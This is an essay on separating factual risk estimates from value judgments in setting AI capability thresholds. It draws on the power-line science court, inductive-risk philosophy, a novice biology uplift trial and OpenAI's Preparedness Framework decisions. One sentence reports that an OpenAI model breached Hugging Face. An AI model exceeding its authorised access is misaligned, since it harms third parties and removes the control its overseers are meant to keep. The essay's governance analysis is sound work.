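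Before any hearing, a referee would collect factual statements from both sides, find out which ones they already agreed on and try to settle differences over wording. The referee could not force anyone to cooperate. The sociologist Allan Mazur decided to test whether a referee could do this, and *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, first published in 1979) reports the result.

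The dispute was about new high-voltage power lines in New York State and Minnesota. Opponents feared that the electromagnetic fields around the lines would harm people's health. They also objected to companies forcing farmers to sell land, and worried that the lines would encourage the building of nuclear power stations. Proof that the fields were harmless would not have answered their other objections.

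Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, were the leading technical critics of the lines. Mazur refereed between them and four experts who had argued that the fields were not hazardous. He asked all six to help him list the disputed facts. Mazur, Marino and Becker decided to write about the exercise together only afterwards.

Marino and Becker's first list made three claims: (1) the fields can cause biological effects in people, (2) they are likely to do so around high-voltage lines, and (3) nobody can show that any likely effect is harmless. Most of the other experts criticised the list as vague and untestable. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, "likely" had no definition, and the first and third claims could be refuted only by proving that something doesn't exist. Mazur, Marino and Becker compare this to a claim that drinking five gallons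 of apple juice a year is harmful. Judges could never reject that claim completely, because they would need evidence about every possible illness.

A number doesn't always make a claim precise. One scientist suggested that a science court examine whether supersonic aircraft would reduce ozone in the stratosphere by "up to 20 percent". Even a tiny reduction would have made that statement true. An AI panel would face the same problem if asked whether a model could raise the risk of an attack by up to 20%.

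Marino and Becker then rewrote their list to compare people who had been exposed to the field of a specified 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years with people who hadn't. They claimed that the two groups would differ in growth, stress, nervous and cardiovascular function, and behaviour, and they gave measurable examples of each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time.

Two of the four experts found the new list specific enough to disagree with. A third still thought it almost impossible to judge. He wanted the list to specify field strength and exposure time more precisely, and to name every indicator in advance. Otherwise, Marino and Becker could respond to a negative result by suggesting something else to measure. The fourth expert didn't comment.

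Besides naming every indicator, the two sides would have had to agree beforehand on which pattern of results would count as evidence of harm. The revised list gives 18 examples. If a study tested each one at the usual 5% significance level, and the indicators were independent, a harmless line would still appear to have at least one effect about 60% of the time.

The exchange did clear up one misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had believed that one of their opponents considered biological effects from weak fields impossible, but he told Mazur he didn't think so. The two sides had been in conflict for about three years with almost no direct contact.

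Despite this progress, the experts who defended the lines refused to take part in anything like a science court. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science", and another feared that a debate would give Marino's arguments credibility they didn't deserve. A third worried that an untested court might contradict the National Academy of Sciences and disrupt the country's electricity system. Even after agreeing on the question, people have little reason to help produce a public finding if they expect to lose from it.

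Mazur, Marino and Becker call the attempt to separate the facts largely successful. Two of the three were parties to the dispute, so their verdict deserves some caution, but they also report their opponents' criticisms and the refusal at the end. They argue that a credible report on the facts would be worth having even if it changed no adversary's mind, because it would help undecided members of the public.

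An AI company might refuse to take part for similar reasons, since it could reasonably expect a public comparison of its risk estimates with its critics' to do it more harm than good. Such a refusal could undermine a voluntary process, but a regulator with the legal power to block a release could make participation a condition of approval.

### Two proposals for AI thresholds

For AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend starting with the value judgment, in the form of a risk threshold. Analysts then use risk models to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that threshold and the safeguards that would bring it back down. American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to judge whether power stations need new general requirements.

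Koessler and colleagues accept that nobody can yet model every route from an AI model to a harm, so they suggest starting with a few important scenarios. Analysts could then estimate where the capability threshold should be from data on near misses and small-scale harm, from trends, and from tests of how much the estimate changes when an assumption changes. The resulting threshold would inform the decision but not determine it, because the risk estimates are so unreliable.

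Starting with risk lets a company measure different dangers in the same unit. If it instead sets separate limits for biology and cyberattacks, only by describing worrying capabilities, it might tolerate ten times as many expected deaths in one area as in the other without noticing. If it uses the same risk threshold for both, any difference has to be deliberate.

This sequence separates the two judgments in time, but the same staff at a company could make both. Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement that also divides the work between organisations, with developers estimating the risk and regulators applying the tolerance. Independent experts would audit the developers' risk models before regulators certified an AI system for deployment. Developers would keep updating these risk models as they learn from evaluations, incidents and attempts to break the safeguards. The paper leaves the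 choice of tolerances to policymakers and democratic debate.

Both papers describe designs but report no trials. The closest AI studies have each collected only one of the two kinds of judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute collected probabilities but did not ask anyone how much risk a deciding body should accept. The Australian survey that Noetel described collected the public's views on trade-offs but had no expert panel to estimate how particular capabilities affect the risk. Anterola and colleagues combined a risk estimate with a limit, but they chose the limit themselves.

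### A composite procedure for an AI panel

An AI panel could use the following procedure, which combines parts of the Denver case, the science court and the two AI proposals. None of them includes every step.

1. The deciding body lists the harms it cares about, with a unit and a period for each, such as attacks per year that kill at least 1,000 people. It also lists the options it is willing to consider, such as free release, release with safeguards or no release.
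2. A referee turns the list into factual questions that evidence could answer, and sends the draft to experts who disagree with one another. They can object to the wording but not to the choice of harms.
3. Each member of the deciding body records a tolerance for each harm before seeing any estimates. The record states what benefits the member had in mind and whether the tolerance applies to the mean estimate or a more cautious one. The referee doesn't show it to the assessors.
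4. The assessors estimate the probability of each harm for each combination of capability level and option. They don't recommend a threshold.
5. Analysts publish a table of the capability thresholds that follow from a wide range of tolerances, including the recorded ones.
6. The deciding body chooses a threshold and publishes its reasons, including its reasons for any change to the recorded tolerances.

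Suppose that the assessors return the worried and sceptical estimates from the imaginary panel on attacks that kill 1,000 people. The worried estimates for the four capability levels were 0.05%, 0.5%, 3% and 10% a year, and the sceptical ones were a tenth of those. The analysts' table might look like this, with each entry giving the lowest level that needs a restriction:

| Highest yearly risk tolerated | Worried estimates | Average of the two | Sceptical estimates |
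|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| 0.2% | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| 2% | Level 3 | Level 4 | None |
| 5% | Level 4 | Level 4 | None |

If every member of the deciding body recorded a tolerance of 0.2%, the choice between levels 2 and 3 would depend only on whose estimates are right. The body could commission a study of that question before deciding. If half the members recorded 0.2% and the other half 2%, they would disagree about the threshold even if they all believed the higher risk estimates, and no study of the risk could settle the disagreement. The members would have to argue about values or vote.

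A single tolerance can also produce more than one threshold. Suppose the tolerance is 0.2% and safeguards prevent 80% of the risk. On the worried estimates, safeguards reduce the risk at level 2 from 0.5% to 0.1%, which is within the tolerance. At level 3 they reduce it from 3% to 0.6%, which is still too high, so the company would have to find better safeguards or withhold the model. The tolerance in this procedure is an upper limit on the risk that remains after safeguards, so safeguards can be worth their cost and still be insufficient.

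Publishing the whole table, instead of just the row the deciding body picked, lets outsiders with different values find the threshold they prefer. It also makes the assessors' job clearer, since they can defend their estimates without defending any particular row.

The first step still gives the deciding body a great deal of influence. If it leaves economic losses off the list of harms, a model that helps criminals steal billions but causes no deaths will never cross a threshold. The assessors should therefore be able to report publicly that they expect a serious harm that isn't on the list, and leave the deciding body to judge whether that harm should count.

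### Can people state a tolerance in the abstract?

Slovic's work suggests that people form a risk tolerance only when someone asks for it. If so, a member of the deciding body might write down 0.1% because it sounds small, and recording that answer in advance would only preserve a guess.

Denver's raters judged whole bullets, so they didn't have to state a weight in the abstract. An AI panel could similarly ask its members whether they would release each of several hypothetical models that differ in risks, benefits and the drawbacks of restricting them. If a member would release a very useful model with a 0.1% risk but withhold an equally useful one with a 0.5% risk, the highest risk they would accept for benefits of that size is somewhere between 0.1% and 0.5%.

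Researchers have used this approach for many kinds of decision. In *Bailing and Jailing the Fast and Frugal Way* (2001), Dhami and Ayton asked 81 British judges to make bail decisions in 41 hypothetical cases that differed in, for example, the seriousness of the offence. Seven cases were duplicates, so the researchers could check whether each judge was consistent. An AI panel should include duplicates too. In studies that repeat cases, most people's first and second answers have been only moderately correlated, so the organisers should expect a range for each member, not an exact figure.

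The organisers can then concentrate on cases where the range of a member's answers would change the threshold. On the sceptical estimates, the threshold changes between level 3 and level 4 near a risk of 0.3%. A member whose answers vary between 0.1% and 0.5% could be choosing either level, so that member should get more questions about risks near 0.3%.

The hypothetical models need to include some risky ones with few benefits and some safe ones with many. If the riskiest models are always the most useful, an analyst can't tell whether a panel member who chooses to release them tolerates risk or places a high value on the benefits.

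People can also consider only so much at once. In this kind of study, statistical models of people's judgments have typically contained only about three features, and many participants ignore much of the information they receive. The Denver raters had three qualities to weigh, which happened to suit them well. A panel member asked to weigh a dozen AI harms in every case would probably focus on two or three and neglect the rest. The organisers could ask about a few harms at a time, but someone would then have to combine the answers.

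People are also poor at describing the weights behind their own decisions, but they are better at picking them out when researchers show them several sets. The organisers could use this as a check by showing each member several tolerances, including the one that fits that member's decisions, and asking which is theirs. A member who doesn't pick the one that fits should go through the cases again before the referee records anything.

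These methods make the question easier to answer, but they can't produce a number for a panel member who would withhold every model with any risk of mass death.

### Changing a tolerance after seeing the result

A recorded tolerance is binding only if a law or contract makes it so. A government that recorded 0.2% might find that this limit would restrict a popular model from a national company, and then decide that its real tolerance was 2%.

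Banning all changes would be too strict, because people often learn what they value by seeing what follows from it. Hammond's research group encouraged this with a computer program called POLICY, which displayed the weights behind people's judgments and let them try out changes and see the effect on their disagreements with others. This feedback helped people resolve conflicts faster. A member who recorded 0.2% and then learned that the limit would cut thousands of biologists off from a useful tool might have a good reason to reconsider.

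Much of this learning can happen before the real estimates arrive. The organisers could show the deciding body several possible results and ask, for example, whether it would still insist on 0.2% if the estimate for a very useful model were 0.3%, or 3%. Members who would accept the higher risk should raise their tolerance then, before they know which companies would gain.

The body should be able to change its limit later, but only publicly. Because the record includes the benefits each member had in mind, outsiders can check whether a change follows from new information. Raising the limit would be reasonable if a study found that the model's medical benefits were much larger than expected. If the only change is that the risk estimate exceeded the limit, the body would have to explain why it now accepts ten times the risk. In the example, raising the limit from 0.2% to 2% means accepting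 up to 20 expected deaths a year instead of two.

Using the same units for every harm provides another check, because it makes convenient exceptions easier to notice. If a body raises its tolerance for deaths from biological attacks to allow a particular model, it should either do the same for deaths from cyberattacks or explain the difference. It might have a good explanation, such as greater benefits from biological research.

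A firm limit also shifts pressure from the limit to the risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds increase the incentive to produce low estimates. Suppose the limit is 0.2% and a company's honest estimate is 0.3%, calculated by multiplying the values for four steps in a risk model. Reducing each value by 10% would bring the result just below the limit, and a 10% change in a rough guess about the number of attackers would be very hard to detect.

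Hiding the tolerance from the assessors helps only until the first decision is published. After that, everyone who estimates the risk of the next model knows what figure to aim for, so the procedure depends more on independent audits like those Touzet and colleagues describe. The auditors would do best to estimate each step themselves before looking at the company's figures, because small reductions that all favour release are easier to see in a step-by-step comparison than in a single total.

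## Whether experts can give estimates free of value judgments

Some philosophers argue that even honest experts have to make value judgments when they estimate risk, because evidence is never complete and mistakes have consequences. Auditors can look for a company that shades its estimates to get a model released, but on this view value judgments are part of the job itself. Experts would have to make them even if they avoided the bias seen in some psychological experiments, where dread of an outcome raises people's estimates.

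### Rudner's argument

The best-known version comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* ("qua" means "in the role of"). It has six steps:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
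5. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.
6. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compares a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Suppose selling a bad batch of buckles is nine times as bad as discarding a good one. Under the cut-off rule based on how bad each error is, the manufacturer should accept the batch if the chance that it is defective is below 10%. If selling a poisonous drug is 9,999 times as bad as discarding a safe one, the limit falls to 0.01%. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence when the two errors have unequal consequences.

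Statisticians face the problem when they choose a significance level. Henschen criticises Rudner's argument in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* but gives a useful example of it. Researchers expose 100 rats to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and leave another 100 unexposed. They find tumours in 25 of the exposed rats and 15 of the others. If dioxin were harmless, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. Researchers who use the 5% level would conclude that dioxin causes cancer, while those who use the 1% level would not conclude this from the same data.

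The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act. On his view, a scientist who wants only the truth can choose a degree of caution without considering the practical consequences. Henschen defends this view with the example of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. Physicists had good reason to demand very strong evidence before announcing it, because a false discovery would have misdirected later research.

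That may work for physics, but a standard designed to protect future research can protect the public poorly. At the 1% level, researchers would report that the rat study found no significant effect, and a regulator could easily read that as "safe".

An AI panel that announces that a model "gives novices no meaningful help" has accepted a hypothesis, so it has also decided how much evidence is enough. Ashford (1988), in *Science and Values in the Regulatory Process*, treated a similar question, what level of evidence is sufficient to require action, as central to regulation. If the panel answers that question without saying so, it makes part of the decision that belongs to the deciding body.

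### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected step 1. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let other people decide what to do.

Suppose tests show a 99.9% chance that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the claim on behalf of both will use the wrong standard for one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, since it would be too strict for the monkeys. If the scientist reports the probability, the vet and the doctor can each apply their own standard.

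This is a strong argument for asking a threshold panel for numbers instead of verdicts. Governments with cut-offs of 2.5% and 0.25% can use the same estimate, but a panel that reports only that the risk is "not significant" has chosen the more tolerant cut-off.

Rudner anticipated this reply in his 1953 paper, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.6% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.6%, and so must still judge whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that those difficulties might be fatal to it.

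Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, sides with Rudner. She argues that an estimate of uncertainty could be wrong, so someone has to judge whether it is reliable enough. If researchers estimate the uncertainty of that estimate, someone has to make the same judgment about the new one. Henschen replies that this regress is short in practice. In the rat study, the probability that dioxin is harmless depends on some statistical assumptions, which depend on whether the researchers assigned the rats properly and read the slides correctly. Researchers can put a rough probability on having done both correctly and stop there.

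Henschen is right that the levels of uncertainty eventually end, but Rudner could still ask why the researchers were entitled to stop there. A better answer is that extra levels needn't change what the assessor reports. Suppose an assessor thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1%. The expected-loss rule uses the mean, 0.6%. An assessor who also doubts that the two are equally likely can average again and still report one number. A deciding body that wants extra protection against poorly understood dangers can ask for the range as well.

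The harder problem is where the probabilities come from. Suppose the rat results are five times as likely if dioxin causes cancer as if it doesn't. A toxicologist who previously put the chance that dioxin causes cancer at 50% should now put it at 83%, while one who started at 10% should now put it at 36%. Jeffrey admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of probability, and there is still no agreed method for choosing the starting point. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, concludes that recommending a probability is itself a decision, and so involves values.

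The toxicologists may have started in different places because they had read different studies rather than because their values differed. But without an agreed method, values could still influence the answer, and an outsider would struggle to tell when they had. A panel can reduce this problem by publishing the result for several starting points.

### Douglas on method, data and interpretation

Rudner focused on the end of an inquiry, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists face inductive risk earlier, when they choose a method, record their data and interpret the results.

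Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, in which researchers gave rats one of three doses or none for two years, then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. A pathologist who calls the doubtful slides cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may cause needless regulation, while one who calls them healthy makes it look safer and may leave people exposed. An industry-sponsored review in the 1990s made dioxin look less potent and helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

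The researchers also had to choose a model for estimating the risk at lower doses from the results. Toxicologists disagree about whether some carcinogens have a safe dose or carry some risk even in tiny amounts. Douglas thinks scientists choosing between such models should consider which mistake would be worse.

Henschen objects that these early risks all contribute to the uncertainty of the final result, so scientists can report them there. If a pathologist finds clear tumours in 20 of 100 rats and can't classify another 10, scientists can report a cancer rate of between 20% and 30% without deciding whether a needless regulation is worse than a cancer.

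This works when researchers know which cases are doubtful and how much they matter, but often they don't. Douglas points out that studies of disease in human populations often rely on death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rates well enough to carry them through the calculation. Ranges also grow quickly when a risk model has several steps. If the highest reasonable value for each of four steps is three times the lowest, the highest final estimate is 81 times the lowest. A panel might then report a yearly risk between 0.05% and 4%, which would be little help to a deciding body with a cut-off of 2.5%.

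Douglas distinguishes between using values to set the standard of evidence, which she accepts, and using them in place of evidence, which would let scientists believe whatever suits their politics. A pathologist may demand a second opinion before calling a slide healthy, because missing a cancer would be serious, but may not call the slide healthy to avoid a finding that would close a factory. Elliott (2011) notes that several earlier philosophers, including Hempel, made a similar distinction.

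Critics think Douglas's view gives value judgments too much influence. In one of her cases, the evidence that a pollutant causes respiratory failure is uncertain, but pollution controls are cheap, so she thinks a scientist could responsibly suggest that the evidence sufficiently supports the claim. *The Myth of Objective Scientists*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, objects that political considerations would then dictate how scientists interpret knowledge.

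The objection is especially serious for a threshold panel, because the deciding body's cut-off already reflects how bad an attack would be. An expert who reports 3% instead of 1% out of caution counts the stakes twice, as does a committee that picks a high percentile because the harm is large. Douglas's distinction is a reasonable guide for a scientist who has to give a verdict. But an assessor who supplies a probability for someone else's formula should leave the stakes out of the number and use them only to decide what to investigate most carefully.

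Douglas considers giving the ethical judgments to outside overseers, but she thinks they would need authority at every stage of the research and would still miss things that only the scientists could see. For example, before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists realised that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a risk that few people outside the project could have thought of. Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was negligible.

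Assessors therefore can't ignore consequences altogether. They have to notice which technical choices could change the decision, and either report the result under each choice or ask the deciding body which error it would rather risk. Winsberg describes a similar proposal by the philosopher Wendy Parker, in which the users of research give scientists a brief that includes their attitudes to inductive risk. Testers face similar technical choices when they measure what an AI model can do.

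### Hedged statements and required formats

The philosopher Gregor Betz replied to this line of argument in 2013. He argued that scientists can weaken a claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt. Instead of choosing between "dioxin causes cancer" and "dioxin is safe", or giving a precise probability, they can give a range, say only that an outcome is possible, or state what follows from an assumption. Even "we don't know" can be a well-supported finding. Some risk of error always remains, but Betz thinks it is no greater than the risk in facts that policymakers already take for granted, such as that plutonium is toxic.

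Henschen discusses a conditional version that suits threshold panels. Seismologists who think there is a 5% chance of a major earthquake can tell residents to leave if being at home in an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as evacuating, without having to announce that the town is safe. After the 2009 earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila, a court sentenced members of an advisory panel to six years in prison over reassurances given beforehand, though an appeal court later acquitted all but one. The imaginary AI panel's assessors could likewise report the cost at which safeguards stop being worthwhile.

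Betz's main example was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its authors use a standard vocabulary for uncertainty that distinguishes "likelihood" from "confidence" (Dethier 2023). They can therefore express high confidence that a quantity is "likely" (at least 66% probable) to be within a certain range.

*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (Steele, 2012) had made a related argument before Betz's defence appeared. Rudner assumed that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses, and Steele generalises this to any form in which scientists have to communicate their results. An adviser's beliefs rarely fit the required form exactly, so the adviser has to choose the least bad misfit.

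Suppose an AI risk panel's form offers three boxes for the yearly risk of an attack: below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, and above 1%. An expert thinks there is a 55% chance that the middle box is right and a 45% chance that the top one is. If the expert ticks the top box because understating the risk would be worse, that is a value judgment. Ticking the middle box because it is more likely to be right is also a value judgment, because it treats the two errors as equally bad.

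Steele also strengthens Rudner's answer to Jeffrey by distinguishing private from public decisions. Someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake can act on a vague feeling about the ice, but a government adviser has to write down something other people can use.

Steele's argument holds for any reporting format, but it matters more for some than for others. If the expert could write "0.9%" or draw a distribution, they would have much less to translate. Rounding 0.62% to 0.6% is also a choice, but it affects the decision only if the cut-off lies between the two figures. The people who design a panel's forms can therefore greatly reduce the problem, but they can't remove it.

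The organisers also have to summarise the answers. If one expert says 3% and another says 0.3%, the ordinary average is 1.65%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.95%. With a cut-off of 1%, the choice of average determines whether the model needs safeguards. Magnus argues that no formula for combining individual judgments can effectively capture what a scientific community thinks, especially in the cases that matter most. There may be good statistical reasons for preferring one average, but the organisers should choose it before they see the answers, and they should also publish the individual estimates.

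Schroeder's *An Ethical Framework for Presenting Scientific Results to Policy-Makers* offers a standard for these choices, which is that scientists should help policymakers make informed decisions, just as doctors should help patients do so. A vague statement can fail that standard even if it is true. A panel that reports only that an attack is "possible" is very unlikely to be wrong, but it tells the deciding body nothing it couldn't have guessed.

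### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Inductive risk comes from uncertainty. But even assessors who knew everything that would happen would still have difficulty keeping value judgments out of their estimates, because many words in risk questions both describe and evaluate.

Dupré's *Fact and Value* uses "violent" as an example of a word that both describes and criticizes. A sociologist can measure how violent a country is by counting murders and assaults, but most people would also take "violent country" as a criticism. A psychologist could define a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour, but telling parents that their son is violent would still sound like a criticism of him and probably of them.

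"Misuse" works the same way. Suppose two experts agree that 40 people used an AI model to find security flaws in hospital software, and that 15 of them had no permission but reported the flaws to the hospitals. One expert counts 40 cases of misuse and the other counts 25. They disagree only about whether those 15 people misused the model, and further study of the 40 people would not settle that. "Harm" raises similar questions, such as whether a worker who loses a job to a cheaper machine has been harmed or has just suffered a loss. "Catastrophic" adds a judgment about how bad an outcome has to be, which is why the experts in the large Delphi survey could have had such different events in mind.

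A deciding body can define value-laden terms factually. For example, it can define misuse as unauthorised access to a computer system, or a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Experts can then count cases or estimate probabilities without sharing the body's values.

Dupré thinks this achieves less than it seems to. People wouldn't know what to do with a score of 84 on a technical scale of assertiveness unless someone told them whether that was bad. A precise definition is useful only if it captures what people cared about in the ordinary word, so values guide the choice of definition. He gives the example of rape within marriage, which the law once treated as impossible because it assumed that a wife had no right to refuse her husband. Anyone who counted rapes under that definition, however carefully, would have left those cases out because of a moral assumption.

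Dupré concludes that there is no sharp distinction between fact and value in matters that people care about. His examples show that someone has to make a value judgment when defining a term, but not that everyone who uses the definition has to make it again. An expert who thinks 1,000 deaths is an absurd cutoff can still estimate the probability of an event that kills 1,000 people.

A threshold panel should therefore leave the definitions to the deciding body and check them for further evaluative words. If a catastrophe were defined as an event that causes "serious disruption", the experts would still have to judge what counts as serious. The panel's report should also describe the event instead of using the label, so that readers don't have to guess what a 2% chance of "catastrophe" means.

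### Is separation impossible, partial or attainable?

Brown, a philosopher of science, notes that most specialists, but not all, reject the value-free ideal. There are three main positions on whether threshold panels can separate factual from value judgments: that they can't, that they can with enough hedging, and that only a partial separation is possible but it is still useful.

Winsberg makes a strong case that separation is impossible in practice, though he accepts that facts and values differ. People often decide what to do and then have trouble working out which beliefs and preferences led them there. Someone who tells a friend it is safe to cross in front of a truck has combined a guess about its speed with a view about how bad a collision would be. The relevant values are also very detailed. A faulty belt buckle might cause embarrassment in a classroom or a fatal fall on a mountain,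 and each possibility needs its own weight. Winsberg concludes that neither scientists nor the public can write down their values for others to apply, so scientists may have to make their technical choices together with the people affected.

Hicks (2023) argues in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* that because reasonable scientists can nearly always defend another method or ask for more data, a group with enough money can usually find a credentialed expert to support its side. He uses the word "façade" for the claim that all consideration of consequences belongs to the political side of risk regulation.

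Winsberg and Hicks are right that values can affect many technical choices and that nobody could list them all, but those values won't necessarily change the decision. In the earlier example of safeguards against an epidemic, hidden values would have had to inflate the experts' estimate almost 50-fold to change it. In other cases a shift of 20% might be enough, and then Winsberg's proposal to involve the people affected makes more sense.

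The case that hedging can fully separate facts from value judgments rests on Betz's observation that an adviser can always retreat to a weaker statement. That is true, at least for practical purposes, but a panel also has to say something useful, and the weakest statements are compatible with every possible threshold. Gundersen's *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant* reports a similar tension in interviews with climate scientists who had written for the IPCC. They supported value freedom as an ideal, but their views on scientists' moral responsibility and on producing policy-relevant results challenged it.

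Those who think separation is partial but useful can accept most of the arguments on both sides. Dressel's *Inductive risk* discusses a version of the value-free ideal that asks scientists to avoid significant value judgments "as much as possible". A few unavoidable value judgments wouldn't refute that version. Carrier's *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (2021) recommends that advisers state values as separate premises without endorsing them, and offer several policy packages that serve different goals. The main danger is that a panel will describe its estimates as purely factual when they still depend on some value judgments, and people will trust them too much.

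This position fits threshold panels best. Rudner's argument holds against panels that issue verdicts, but a panel that reports probabilities avoids most of it. Value judgments remain in the choice of data, models, formats and definitions. Some matter much more than others, and the panel can often test how much one matters by repeating the calculation with a different choice. Suppose one defensible model puts the yearly risk at 0.4%, another puts it at 4%, and the cut-off is 2.5%. The assessors should give the deciding body both results, explain the evidence for each model, and let that body decide which mistake it would rather risk. They shouldn't choose a model because of the stakes or average the two results without saying so.

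## Value choices inside AI capability assessments

Before a deciding body compares a risk with its tolerance, AI developers and testers make choices that affect how much risk the public will bear. They decide what counts as proof of a dangerous ability, how to score a model that breaks the rules of a test, what to compare the model with, and which harms and attackers to consider. These choices look technical, and most have sensible reasons, but only some of those reasons appear in published policies and papers.

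### The burden of proof in a laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial whose result forecasters had overestimated. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLMs ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

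The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the LLM group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the LLMs might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. A company could accurately report that the LLMs had no significant effect, and a critic could accurately reply that the trial doesn't rule out a large one.

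The company's statement relies on a rule that treats a model as harmless until the data show otherwise. At the usual 5% significance level, this rule limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% but does not limit the chance of missing a danger. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that if LLMs had really doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting it. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds 27% of the time. They had planned the trial's size around much higher success rates (18.8% and 40.4%), but the tasks turned out harder than their consultants and pilot tests had suggested.

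A regulator could reverse the burden and require the developer to show that the effect is smaller than some margin. Given the trial's 95% interval, the developer would fail if the margin were a doubling of the success rate but pass if it were a tripling. Better evidence would help but is expensive. By a standard approximation, researchers would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in this trial, for an 80% chance of detecting doubled odds. Until someone pays for that larger trial, the public bears the risk under the first rule, whereas reversing the burden leaves the developer facing the restriction.

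Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they added because so few people had finished. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance of some increase. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, their figures imply these probabilities:

| Increase in success on a typical task | Approximate probability |
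|---|---|
| Any increase | 85% |
| More than 1.5-fold | 40% |
| More than twofold | 13% |
| More than threefold | 1% |

With a table like this, the deciding body can choose the burden of proof itself. It would restrict these models if a 10% chance of a twofold increase were enough for it to act, but not if it wanted to be at least 50% sure. It should choose both the margin and the probability before the trial.

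How the researchers treated dropouts also affected one result. Among everyone who enrolled, 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a difference just short of significance (P = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Counting everyone is the usual way to keep a comparison fair, but a committed attacker probably resembles the people who kept coming. The second result is still fairly weak evidence because it is one of several the researchers tested.

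A panel also has to decide whether partial progress matters. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which would worry someone who expects attackers to have more than eight weeks.

Hong and colleagues were open about most of this. They registered the main outcome in advance, published calculations of what they could have missed, and warned that the result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. But their summary that LLMs "did not substantially increase" completion includes a judgment about how large an increase counts as substantial. A company that quoted only that sentence to justify a release would adopt this judgment and leave out the warning.

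### When a company "cannot rule out" a capability

OpenAI has sometimes reversed the burden of proof. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets its capability thresholds, has two levels, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. In February 2026, OpenAI said in its system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that it was treating the model as High as a precaution.

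OpenAI applied similar reasoning to the higher level in August 2026, while it was still developing its Astra model. It announced that early results were so strong that "we cannot rule out the critical capability level at this time". Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical but had paused any work on it that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI was following the approach it took in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

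The precautions disrupted OpenAI's own work. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) intended to prepare models for deployment, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI said these measures were part of a wider tightening of its standards, which came after another of its models breached the AI company Hugging Face. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

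If OpenAI had required proof before acting, it would have continued for several more weeks under weaker security with a model it later judged Critical. If biologists applied OpenAI's rule to the laboratory trial, they would have to conclude that they can't rule out a doubling of novices' success, and that models from mid-2025 should have had safeguards. The two rules would give opposite answers on much of the evidence that testers obtain.

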